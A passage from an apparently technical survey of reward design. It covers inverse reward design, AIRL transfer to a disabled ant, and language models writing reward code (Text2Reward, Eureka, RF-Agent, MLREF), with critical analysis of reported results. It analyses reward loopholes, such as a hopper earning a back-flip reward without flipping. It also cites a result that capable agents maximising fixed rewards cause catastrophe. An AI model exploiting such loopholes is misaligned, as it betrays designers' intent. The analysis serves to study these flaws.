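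The amount of information the designer provides, in whatever form, limits how well the agent can identify the intended reward. In the grass-and-lava example, the designer's choice of proxy conveys about 0.7 bits, all about grass, while identifying one of the six candidates takes about 2.6 bits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which very capable agents in complex environments cause catastrophe by maximising a fixed reward for outcomes, unless that reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Step-by-step worst-case planning does not automatically escape this result, because taking the minimum over a fixed set of candidate rewards in each state produces another fixed reward. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities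 by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

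## An ant with disabled legs: moving a learned reward to a changed body

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, so unlike inverse reward design, it doesn't need someone to write a reward first. If the aim is only to reproduce the behaviour, copying the expert's actions is simpler. The inferred reward becomes useful when the body or the surroundings change, because the old actions may then stop working.

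In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) inferred a reward from demonstrations by a healthy ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They then used this reward to train a new policy for an ant with two disabled legs.

### Inferring a reward by telling two agents apart

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy together with a *discriminator*. The discriminator is a classifier that looks at single steps of behaviour and estimates whether they came from the expert or from the policy. For action a in state s, its estimate of the probability that the expert produced the step is

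$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses a. Since the policy provides this number, the discriminator only has to learn the function f. For example, if the policy chooses an action with probability 0.2 and exp f is 0.6, then D = 0.75, so the step is three times as likely to have come from the expert as from the policy.

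During training, the policy's reward for a step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. In the example this is log 3, or about 1.1. The reward is therefore higher for actions that are more typical of the expert than of the policy. In each round, AIRL collects new behaviour from the policy, retrains the discriminator to tell that behaviour from the demonstrations, and updates the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Ideally this continues until the discriminator can do no better than guess. D is then 0.5 everywhere, and exp f equals the expert's probability of choosing each action.

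An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also trains a policy against a discriminator, but its discriminator lacks this structure. After successful training, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step, which is useless as a reward, so only the policy can be reused.

AIRL produces a function f, but in this simple form f is a poor reward to carry over to a changed body. Fu and colleagues assume an expert that acts with some randomness but chooses better actions more often. The log-probability of this expert taking an action equals the action's *advantage*, which is the value of taking that action minus the value of the state.

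### A reward that only copies the expert

A small example shows what goes wrong. A robot moves between two cells, and the one on the right contains a charger. The true reward is 1 for each step that starts at the charger and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The action "right" takes the robot to the right-hand cell or keeps it there, and "left" does the same for the left-hand cell. The expert always chooses "right". (For simplicity, this expert has no randomness.)

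The best possible value is 10 from the charger (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) and 9 from the left-hand cell. Choosing "left" once and then acting optimally gives 9.1 from the charger and 8.1 from the left-hand cell, which is 0.9 less in each case. The advantages are therefore 0 for "right" and −0.9 for "left" in both cells.

A new policy trained on these advantages as its reward always chooses "right", like the expert. Now suppose somebody wires the motor backwards, so that the two actions swap effects. "Right" still earns 0 and "left" earns −0.9, so the policy still chooses "right". If it starts in the left-hand cell, it stays there, with a true return of 0. A policy trained on the true reward would choose "left" and earn 9.

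The same thing happens under any change of dynamics. With advantages as the reward, the expert's action always earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the best policy copies the expert even if its actions now have different effects.

This is consistent with the shaping theorem, even though the advantage is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the value of each cell as the potential. For instance, moving from the left-hand cell to the charger earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. The bonus would remain harmless if it depended on the cell the robot actually reached, because it would then change with the motor. But in a reward for state–action pairs, the bonus is calculated from the cells the actions led to before the motor changed.

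### Separating the reward from the potential

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The designer wants to reuse the reward g, and h is a potential that can account for the rest of the advantage. Since g depends only on the state, it cannot reward an action itself. The example's four advantages are all reproduced when g is 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere, and h takes the values 10 and 9. After training, the designer discards h and trains the new policy on g.

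They also prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, and a state-only g explains the expert's behaviour exactly, then g differs from the true reward by at most a constant and has the same best policies under any dynamics. Conversely, a reward that has the right best policies under all dynamics must be state-only.

The first result requires every state to be *linked* to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. A ring of four cells fails this requirement if every action moves the robot one cell clockwise or anticlockwise, because the robot always alternates between odd and even cells. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward in even cells and subtracting 10 in odd cells changes every policy's return by the same amount, so a learner cannot tell from demonstrations whether the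 reward contains these extra terms. But a new robot that can stand still can stay in an even cell and collect the extra 9 at every step. If the original robot had also been able to stand still, all the cells would have been linked and its demonstrations would have exposed the difference.

A reward that depends only on states cannot directly penalise actions. Many walking rewards include an energy penalty, so they do not fit the theorem's assumption. The restriction also lowered AIRL's scores on an imitation test with no change of dynamics. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 when the reward could also depend on actions. The difference was smaller for the ant, at 1,089.3 against 1,238.6.

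### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues began with randomly generated environments of 16 states and 4 actions, where they could compare the inferred reward with the true one. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward. The version that also depended on actions recovered something close to the advantage, and after the dynamics changed, this inferred reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

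In the next test, a point in a maze had to go around a wall to reach a goal. The way around was on the left in training but on the right in the test, so an agent that repeated the demonstrated route would run into the wall.

The researchers shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. The healthy expert had run sideways, which the disabled ant could not do. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn until it faced forwards and then crawl with its hind legs, a movement that none of the demonstrations contained.

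The average scores over five runs, where higher is better, were:

| What the researchers transferred | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward, states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

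GAN-GCL is an older adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. It performed badly even when the dynamics did not change, so its failure here is weak evidence about transfer. Comparing the two AIRL rewards is more informative, because they differ only in whether they could depend on actions.

In the maze, the inferred reward was almost as good as the true one. With the inferred reward, the disabled ant moved forwards but scored only 41% of what it scored with the true reward. One possible reason is that a crawling ant enters positions that a healthy one rarely does. The theorem assumes that the inferred reward explains the expert's behaviour in every state, but a network trained on a healthy ant has to extrapolate to these positions.

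Later results on the ant vary widely. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports 111.71 for state-only AIRL and 298.09 for a variant that also learns a weight for each state. *f-IRL* (2020) reports 232.5 for a method that matches how often the expert visits each state, but that figure comes from the best run, while the 130.3 for AIRL is an average. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a version of AIRL that reuses old experience failed to retrain the disabled ant. That paper suggests that the leg sizes in the original test may have made retraining easier. The maze result also depends on the set-up. In May 2026, Wizwand's benchmark listing *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* gave AIRL a normalised score of 6, compared with 96 for a newer method, TRIRL.

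Part of this variation may come from the learning algorithm rather than the inferred reward. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) inferred the reward with either PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), then trained on it in the new environment with either algorithm. Inferring with PPO and retraining with SAC performed nearly as well as training SAC on the true reward in all five tests, which included the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice the normal length. Inferring with SAC worked poorly whichever algorithm they used for retraining. They argue that SAC makes the inference unstable because it learns from stored experience generated by older policies.

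### What one expert cannot reveal

These experiments can show only that a reward transferred in particular cases. To guarantee transfer, we need to know which other rewards would also explain the expert's behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate identify these rewards for three standard models of an expert. One always acts optimally, another chooses actions with probabilities that increase with their value, and a third balances return against randomness, as in AIRL. Their analysis allows rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state.

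For all three models, the expert's behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for both states has the same average as a reward of 1,001 for the first and −999 for the second, so no demonstration can distinguish them. If the probability of reaching the first state falls to 49.9%, the average stays at 1 under the equal rewards but falls to −1 under the unequal ones. Skalse and Abate prove that for any change of dynamics, however small, there are two reward functions that explain the same expert's behaviour but rank policies in the new environment as differently as any two reward functions can. The demonstrations place no constraint on the rewards of transitions that never occur in the original environment.

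They prove a similar result for discounting, provided the agent's actions affect what happens next. The inferred reward may contain a potential-based bonus, which is harmless only with the expert's discount factor. Suppose that factor is 0.9 and the potential is 100 in one corner of a room and 0 elsewhere. Entering the corner earns 90, and each later step there earns −10. For the expert, the discounted total for entering and staying forever is zero. If a new agent uses 0.8, the total is 50 and the corner becomes attractive. If it uses 0.99, the total is −900.

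Making the reward depend only on states and actions removes the uneven rewards for different outcomes, but the kind of ambiguity in the two-cell example remains. These are also worst-case results. Skalse and Abate point out that an inferred reward may well be accurate if the true reward is likely to be simple and the algorithm favours simple rewards.

### Watching experts in two environments

Observing a second expert can rule out many of the wrong rewards. In the two-cell example, suppose the designer also watches an expert control the robot with the swapped motor. This expert chooses "left", which is inconsistent with the reward of 0 for "right" and −0.9 for "left". If both experts act with the kind of randomness AIRL assumes, their action probabilities determine the reward for every cell and action, up to a constant.

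Earlier work gave a general condition under which two experts with the same reward are enough, assuming the designer knows both policies exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) studied the case where the designer has only a finite number of demonstrations.

They give an example with two states, 0 and 1, where the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with 75% probability whatever the agent does. The expert has no reason to prefer any action, so the opposite of the true reward explains its behaviour perfectly. In another environment, a single action in state 0 makes staying there slightly more likely. Someone who knew exactly how both experts behave could identify the true reward. But the opposite reward explains both almost perfectly,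 so sampling error could hide the difference. An agent trained on the opposite reward would do badly in a third environment, where it can choose whether to leave state 1.

The solution is to measure how different the environments are. Each expert narrows the possible rewards to the true one plus any potential-based bonus for that environment's dynamics. Geometrically, these rewards form a flat surface, so two experts give two surfaces, and the true reward lies where they cross. If the surfaces are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way.

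Let θ be the smallest angle between the surfaces, leaving out the direction that corresponds to adding a constant. Suppose the experts fall short of the best return under the inferred reward by at most ε̂. In any new dynamics, the policy trained on that reward then falls short of the best true return by at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and on how random the experts are. When θ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the possible loss. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, experts whose randomness gives every action some probability, and environments in which any policy visits every state.

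The guarantee can be very loose. Under the most common model of the expert's randomness, the bound includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). For four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's experiments were more encouraging. They inferred rewards from two experts in a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, then tested the rewards in a south wind and in still air with the actions shifted round. The rewards transferred better to both tests when stronger winds made the two training environments more different.

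Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward from a single expert transfers approximately to sufficiently similar dynamics. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of rewards and do not let them depend on the next state, which rules out a reward of 1,001 for one outcome and −999 for the other. They also bound the loss in return, whereas Skalse and Abate compare how two rewards rank policies, regardless of how much the policies differ in return. If the true reward is small, a loss within the bound may still mean doing the task completely wrong.

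### A more optimistic result for states alone

Zhang and colleagues return to a single expert and a true reward that depends only on the state. They consider the linking condition in Fu and colleagues' theorem too restrictive and hard to check. In its place they use a matrix P, which contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the expert is in control. With n states and a discount factor close to 1, their condition is

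$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=n-1$$

where I is the identity matrix. Since designers rarely know P, Zhang and colleagues treat it as random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely in each row. They prove that as the number of states grows, the condition holds with a probability that approaches 1. They conclude that poor transfer is usually the fault of the learning algorithm, which led them to combine PPO and SAC.

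Random dynamics are an unrealistic assumption for a robot, because they let almost any state follow any other, while a real leg can only move to nearby positions. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to environments with a limited number of known obstacles, but in their maze simulations the matrix deviated more from the predicted pattern as the barriers became wider.

The rank condition is also not sufficient. The environment in which actions have no effect satisfies it, because P − I has rank 1 and there are two states. Yet the opposite of the true reward, which is also state-only, explains the expert there perfectly. The proof averages over the expert's actions, so it does not establish that different actions have different effects. The same environment satisfies Fu and colleagues' linking condition. Their proof works when each action has one definite result, but when results are random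 it relies on an assumption that the averages cannot establish. If the dynamics of each action were drawn randomly and independently, actions would almost certainly have different effects and this problem would disappear. The optimistic conclusion may therefore be right for most random environments, but it is not guaranteed for any particular robot.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Demonstrations from different environments are useful, so a designer with a limited budget has to decide which environments to use. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, focusing on situations where environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or surface friction, but it needs a skilled person to perform every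 demonstration.

Their method first goes through the available environments in turn as a warm-up. It then estimates how much a demonstration in each environment could add to what earlier ones revealed, and requests the next demonstration in the most informative environment. An environment is informative if changing an uncertain part of the reward would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there. In the two-cell example, a demonstration with the swapped motor would expose the error, while another with the original motor would add little.

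Villin and colleagues prove that after a long enough warm-up, the largest loss in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of demonstrations. Adding more environments lengthens the warm-up but does not slow this rate. Other environments may have a further loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, an expert with a known degree of randomness, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If the expert does not quite match the method's assumptions, the bound gains a term proportional to the expert's shortfall. Unlike Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Villin and colleagues do not require every policy to visit every state.

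They tested the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, or from just one of them, and then had to perform in 1,000 new environments. In some sets all ten environments differed from each other to a similar degree. In others the differences were uneven, so a few environments could be much more informative than the rest. The largest losses in the new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs, were:

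| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Older method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy trained to imitate experts in varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

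Choosing environments actively was only slightly better than taking them in turn when the differences were similar, but it reduced the largest loss by about a third when the differences were uneven.

In both kinds of set, a reward inferred in a single environment transferred worse than a policy that copied the expert, which is evidence against the usual argument for inferring rewards. The inferred rewards could depend on actions as well as states, so they had the ambiguity that AIRL's state-only reward is designed to avoid.

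Active choice had a larger advantage in a set of 100 small mazes with randomly placed walls and three goals of different values. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to match the result that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. With a warm-up, it needed about 60. The version without a warm-up also did better in the random environments, although the proof does not cover that version.

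The method often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. When walls block every goal but leave the expert room to move, it wanders at random. Its random movement shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good, which rules out many rewards that demonstrations of successful routes would not rule out.

Villin and colleagues have not yet tried the method on anything like the ant. Each time the method updates the reward, it has to find the best policy for every environment in use. This is quick in a small maze but could take a full training run for each version of a robot. The extra demonstrations would also have to come from easier changes, such as a heavier body or a more slippery floor, because an expert on the disabled ant would already be the policy the designer wants.

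## Language models that write a reward from a task description

Inverse reinforcement learning needs an expert who can already do the task. A large language model, a program trained on text and code, can write a reward from a task description alone, as a short piece of code that the simulator runs at every training step. A designer can read this code term by term, which is impossible with a reward stored in a neural network.

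### From a sentence to a program

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 a one-sentence instruction and an outline of the simulator's code. The outline lists what the reward may use, such as a cube's position or a function that checks whether the gripper is holding the cube. For robot arms, the prompt also lists the usual parts of a reward, such as the distance from the gripper to the object and a penalty for large actions. GPT-4 then explains the task in words and writes a function that returns the reward. This reward is zero-shot, meaning that GPT-4 sees no example rewards before writing it.

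The system runs the function and returns any error message to the model for correction. This step cut the number of zero-shot rewards for robot-arm tasks that failed from 13 of 100 to almost none. Most of the 13 failed because GPT-4 had used variables that did not exist or belonged to a different object. But the step catches only mistakes that stop the program, so it misses errors such as a term with the wrong sign.

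### An ant that should wave one leg

One instruction was to make the simulated four-legged ant stay in place while waving its right front leg. Let h and k be the speeds of that leg's two joints, and u₁ to u₆ the speeds of the joints in the other legs. The torso has height z, horizontal velocity v and angular velocity ω. The zero-shot reward that Xie and colleagues printed is then

$$R=0.2\,(|h|+|k|)-0.1\sum_{i=1}^{6}|u_i|-0.1\,(|v_x|+|v_y|)-|z-0.75|-0.1\,(|\omega_x|+|\omega_y|+|\omega_z|)$$

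**The waving term** is the only positive one, and it depends on how fast the joints turn, not on how far the leg travels. A joint that swings 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to each side once a second and one that trembles by 0.05 radians ten times a second both average 2 radians per second, so both earn 0.4 per step. The leg doesn't have to leave the ground either, so scraping the foot along the floor earns as much as waving it in the air.

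However, trembling is probably not the best behaviour under this reward. A motor with limited torque builds up more speed over a longer swing. If it accelerates for half of the swing and brakes for the other half, a swing four times as wide has twice the average speed. The ant may therefore earn more reward from wide swings, even though the formula itself does not favour them. The reward keeps rising with speed and does not penalise effort, so the highest return may come from thrashing the leg as hard as the rest of the body allows.

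The term for the other legs has half as much weight per joint as the term for waving. If fast waving shakes three of the other joints at the same speed as the two waving ones, the ant loses 0.3 for every 0.4 it gains, so waving faster still increases its reward.

The reward terms for staying in place penalise velocity but not distance from the starting point. An ant that drifts at 0.1 m/s loses only 0.01 per step, but after a minute it is 6 m away.

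The height and rotation terms encourage the ant to hold its torso at 0.75 m and not turn, but no term depends on whether it is upright. Lying on its back with its torso at 0.25 m would reduce its reward by 0.5 per step. The ant could make up for this by moving one joint 2.5 radians per second faster, which may be easy with no weight on its legs.

Xie and colleagues watched videos of 100 test runs and judged that the ant waved its leg successfully in 95, so the reward may have been good enough for that body and that learner. However, they do not define a successful wave, so the success rate does not show how wide or steady the movement was.

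Their printed reward for a back flip is harder to explain. The robot is a one-legged hopper, and its reward increases with the speed of its foot joint and with its forward velocity. A comment in the code equates rotation around the foot joint with a flip. But no term measures whether the body turns over, and the reward falls by 100 whenever the top of the robot is below 1.25 m, as it normally would be when upside down. A hopper could earn this reward by moving forward and wiggling its foot. Xie and colleagues report back flips in all 100 test runs, so a different sample of the code may have trained that policy, or the flips may have come from something other than the intended term.

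Instructions can also be incomplete. The instruction for the ant to lie down did not specify which way up it should be. A person watched the result and asked for the other orientation, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward.

### Eureka: writing, selecting and revising

Text2Reward relies on people to notice such problems. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, automated the revision for tasks that already have a performance measure F. Their system, Eureka, works as follows:

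1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that computes the robot's observations. The prompt contains no example rewards.
2. It writes 16 candidate rewards. Each one must return its terms separately as well as their total.
3. The system trains a policy on every candidate that runs and scores each policy with F.
4. It keeps the best candidate of the round and records how F and each term changed during training.
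5. GPT-4 receives this candidate and its record and writes 16 new versions. The prompt includes advice for reading the record, such as to rescale or drop a term that stayed almost constant.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, so each final reward took up to 400 training runs.

Their printed example shows how revision can correct a reward and also what it can miss. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand to a target orientation. An early version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A later version reversed this by using a term that shrinks with distance. It also added a "penalty" for angular velocity ω above 0.5:

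$$-0.2\,\exp\bigl(-5(\omega-0.5)\bigr)$$

This penalty is almost 0.2 just above the threshold, but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so the term penalises fast spinning less than slow spinning, contrary to its name. Eureka can keep such a mistake because it selects rewards by the score of the trained policy, and fast spinning may even help the hand reach its targets. Someone who reused the term for a task that required gentle handling could end up encouraging fast spinning.

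Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 environments with 10 kinds of robot, from a quadcopter to pairs of human-like hands. They report that it beat expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it matches the 24 tasks on which they say Eureka equalled or beat the experts. The scores come from the best of the five searches, but Eureka was also at a disadvantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards.

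Only the first 16 candidates are zero-shot, because every later prompt includes an earlier reward and its training record. Choosing the best of these 16 still takes up to 16 training runs on the new task. On average, the best rewards from the first round did worse than the human-written ones, but the best from later rounds did better. To test whether revision helps more than extra attempts alone, Ma and colleagues also sampled 32 candidates at once. On both groups of tasks, the best of these did worse than the best after two rounds of 16. When GPT-4 was given only the values of F for its revisions, without the record of each reward term, the average normalised score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

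F itself can omit things people want. For a humanoid, it measured only forward progress. When a person instead described problems with the gait in plain words, GPT-4 wrote a reward that made the humanoid run more slowly, but most of the 20 people shown videos preferred the new gait.

### The average search fails

A single Eureka result does not show how often the method works. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran ten complete searches per task with Eureka and ten with their own system, LEARN-Opt, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, for both.

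LEARN-Opt starts from a written description of the robot and the goal, and needs neither a given F nor the simulator's code. The language model writes its own performance measures. Three separately written evaluation programs then vote on the best candidate in each round.

After each search, Cardenoso and Caarls trained new policies on the final reward with four random seeds, the numbers that determine the random events in training. They then compared the results with those of the simulator's original reward:

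| Task (measure) | Original | Eureka, average | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (squared error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hovering (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
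| Opening a cabinet (share of steps open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Each search trained policies on up to 40 candidate rewards and selected one. On average over ten searches, the selected rewards did worse than the original reward on every task for both systems. The best of the ten searches beat the original on four of the five tasks for each system.

The "best" columns somewhat overstate performance, because Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best search using the same test results that the table reports. They also relied on measures they had defined by hand, so someone who used LEARN-Opt because they had no such measure could not choose between ten searches this way.

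A reward can also depend too much on the random seed used during the search. With that seed, LEARN-Opt's rewards for the ant led to an average speed of 6.27, compared with 5.30 with new seeds. This matters to a designer who wants to reuse the reward, since reuse means training again, but not to one who only wants the policy and can keep the one already trained.

The description given to the model also matters. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure on the cabinet task to a gap between the stated goal and the information in the simulator's code.

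### Searching a tree of rewards

Eureka continues from the best reward of the previous round and discards the rest of its history. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree, where each branch leads from a reward to a revised version of it. Their system decides which reward to revise next with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

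$$Q+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}}+v\right)$$

Q reflects the best scores found on that branch, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N counts how often the search has visited the branch, so the square-root term favours branches visited less often. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of whether the reward would produce an expert policy. It helps early on, when nearly all the scores may be zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so later choices depend more on measured scores.

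The language model can then revise the chosen reward by changing its terms, changing only their weights, combining it with other successful rewards, reasoning about the sequence of revisions that led to it, or writing a deliberately different one.

Gao and colleagues gave each method 80 candidate rewards per task on seven tasks. On their scale, 0 is the score of a policy trained directly on F and 1 that of a policy trained on the human reward:

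| Language model | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.68 |

RF-Agent's better search raised scores with both language models, but giving Eureka the larger model raised its score more than switching to RF-Agent did. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the search still requires a training run for every candidate reward.

### Keeping terms instead of whole rewards

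MLREF, whose formal statement of the reward design problem appeared earlier, makes the individual term the unit of reuse. Liu and colleagues call these terms modules and store them in a pool. The language model first describes four to six modules and then writes the code for each. A reward is a weighted sum of up to five modules from the pool:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_k w_k\,m_k(s,a)$$

Each module receives credit from the language model's judgement of its importance and from the correlation between the module's value and the task score during training, allowing for a delay between them. The system rescales the two credits and averages them to get the module's weight. It also gives modules it has rarely tried a better chance of selection.

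A module's correlation with the score can be misleading. Many quantities rise together as a policy improves, so a module can correlate with the score without having caused the improvement. A module that teaches an essential first step may soon reach its maximum and then stop correlating with the score. If the score stays at zero, the correlation can't be used to judge any module.

In each round, MLREF tries three modified versions of the pool. It merges the modules of the successful ones, keeping the best version of any module that appears more than once. If all three score clearly below the best result so far, it returns to the previous pool and records what failed. Eureka also saves the best reward from all its rounds, so a bad round cannot worsen its final answer. But its next round starts from the bad round's best candidate, which can waste the training runs that follow.

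Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on 17 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 language model, and about 80 training runs per task for each method. They report that MLREF outperformed the better of the other two by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

The locomotion figure depends almost entirely on one task, which is not locomotion at all. The group of seven includes opening a cabinet, where the human reward succeeded only 11% of the time and training directly on F 4%. On the normalised scale, every 7 percentage points therefore count as much as the whole difference between those two results. MLREF's success rate of 99.7% becomes a score of 13.7, while no method scored above 2.6 on any other task in the group. Ma and colleagues had capped such scores at 3 when averaging, to limit the effect of outliers. Recalculating the averages from the published results gives:

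| Method | Published average | With each task capped at 3 | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.14 | 1.83 | 1.64 |
| RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.70 | 1.49 |
| MLREF | 3.29 | 1.76 | 1.56 |

Eureka has the highest average with the cap or without the cabinet. MLREF still improves success with the cabinet from RF-Agent's 70% to nearly 100%, but that isn't evidence of a general 25% advantage in locomotion. RF-Agent's lead over Eureka in its own tests would have remained without the cabinet, at 1.25 against 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.34 against 1.19 with GPT-4o.

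MLREF's results on the ten manipulation tasks were also uneven. It had the highest average success rate, 0.708 against 0.664 for Eureka, but it was the best method on only two tasks and beat Eureka on three: stacking blocks, lifting a pot and pouring from a kettle.

Liu and colleagues also tested MLREF on three tasks with parts of it removed. Without the pool, the average result was 73.2% of the full system's. Nearly all of this loss came from stacking blocks, where the full system's success rate varied widely between seeds (0.313, with a standard deviation of 0.244). Removing the model's written analysis of the task and training results reduced the average to 53.3%. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o reduced it to 40.9%, a larger drop than any change to the method caused.

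The newer comparison also gives a different result for Eureka's first round. Averaged over all tasks, Eureka improved quickly at the start and then levelled off, while MLREF started lower and kept improving. With a stronger language model, later rounds may have less to correct.

In the opening analysis, Liu and colleagues instruct the model not to assume that the behaviour must be smooth, stable or human-like, because surprising behaviour may also succeed. Rewards are selected only by F, so this instruction makes sense if F contains everything the designer wants, but otherwise it encourages the search to find movements the designer would reject.

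### Reuse within a task and between tasks

Most of the reuse in these systems takes place within one task. MLREF's pool starts empty for each new task, so a module that proved useful for the ant is not available for the humanoid. RF-Agent combines rewards only from the same tree. LEARN-Opt also starts each search from scratch. (Hyperagents, a system that improves its own code for designing rewards, carries over the designer instead of the terms.)

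Text2Reward has a mode that does reuse rewards from other tasks. It searches a library for the instruction most similar to the new one and adds the matching reward to the prompt as an example. Xie and colleagues exclude the expert's reward for the task itself, so that GPT-4 cannot simply copy it. The printed rewards for two cube tasks reveal what carried over:

| Reward | Bonus for success | Bonus for grasping |
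|---|---|---|
| Expert's, for lifting a cube | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4's, for moving a cube to a goal | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert's, for moving a cube to a goal | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4's, for lifting a cube | 5 | 1 |

GPT-4 seems to have copied the reward weights from each task to the other. On the cube-moving task, its reward did better than the expert's, and Xie and colleagues take the different weights as a sign that language models can tune them. Copying is a simpler explanation, since the weights exactly match those of another expert reward.

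Examples from other tasks helped most when they showed GPT-4 how to divide a task into stages. They clearly improved the results on two of the six robot-arm tasks that the trained policies could not fully solve. But they could also introduce a condition that didn't suit the new task. With examples, GPT-4 wrote a reward for turning on a tap that uses the same bonuses of 5 and 1 and rewards turning the handle only while the gripper is grasping it. That condition suits lifting a cube, which the robot must grasp first, but a robot can turn on a tap by pushing the handle with one finger. The zero-shot reward had no such condition and worked better.

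In one of Eureka's two examples of reusing a whole reward, Ma and colleagues replaced the first round of the search with a human-written reward for the same task. The results were better than those from the human reward alone or from a search started the usual way, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that people are good at identifying the relevant quantities but less good at turning them into a reward.

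Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. It first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations. The researchers then reused that reward for spinning by giving the hand a repeating sequence of target orientations. The formula did not need to change because the target was already an input, like the commanded velocity in a walking reward. But neither a policy trained from scratch on the sequence nor one trained only on random orientations could complete a single cycle. The policy trained on random orientations completed many cycles in a row after further training on the sequence.

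### Could the models have seen the rewards before?

The language model's training data may have included the benchmark's human-written rewards. If so, the model could produce a good zero-shot reward by reproducing what people found through trial and error instead of solving a new problem.

Ma and colleagues give two answers. First, both of their benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. They acknowledge, however, that many of the tasks were already common in research, so GPT-4 may have seen rewards for older versions of them. Second, they calculated Eureka's reward and the human one for the same steps of behaviour and found that the correlations were mostly weak, weaker still on harder tasks, and negative in a few cases.

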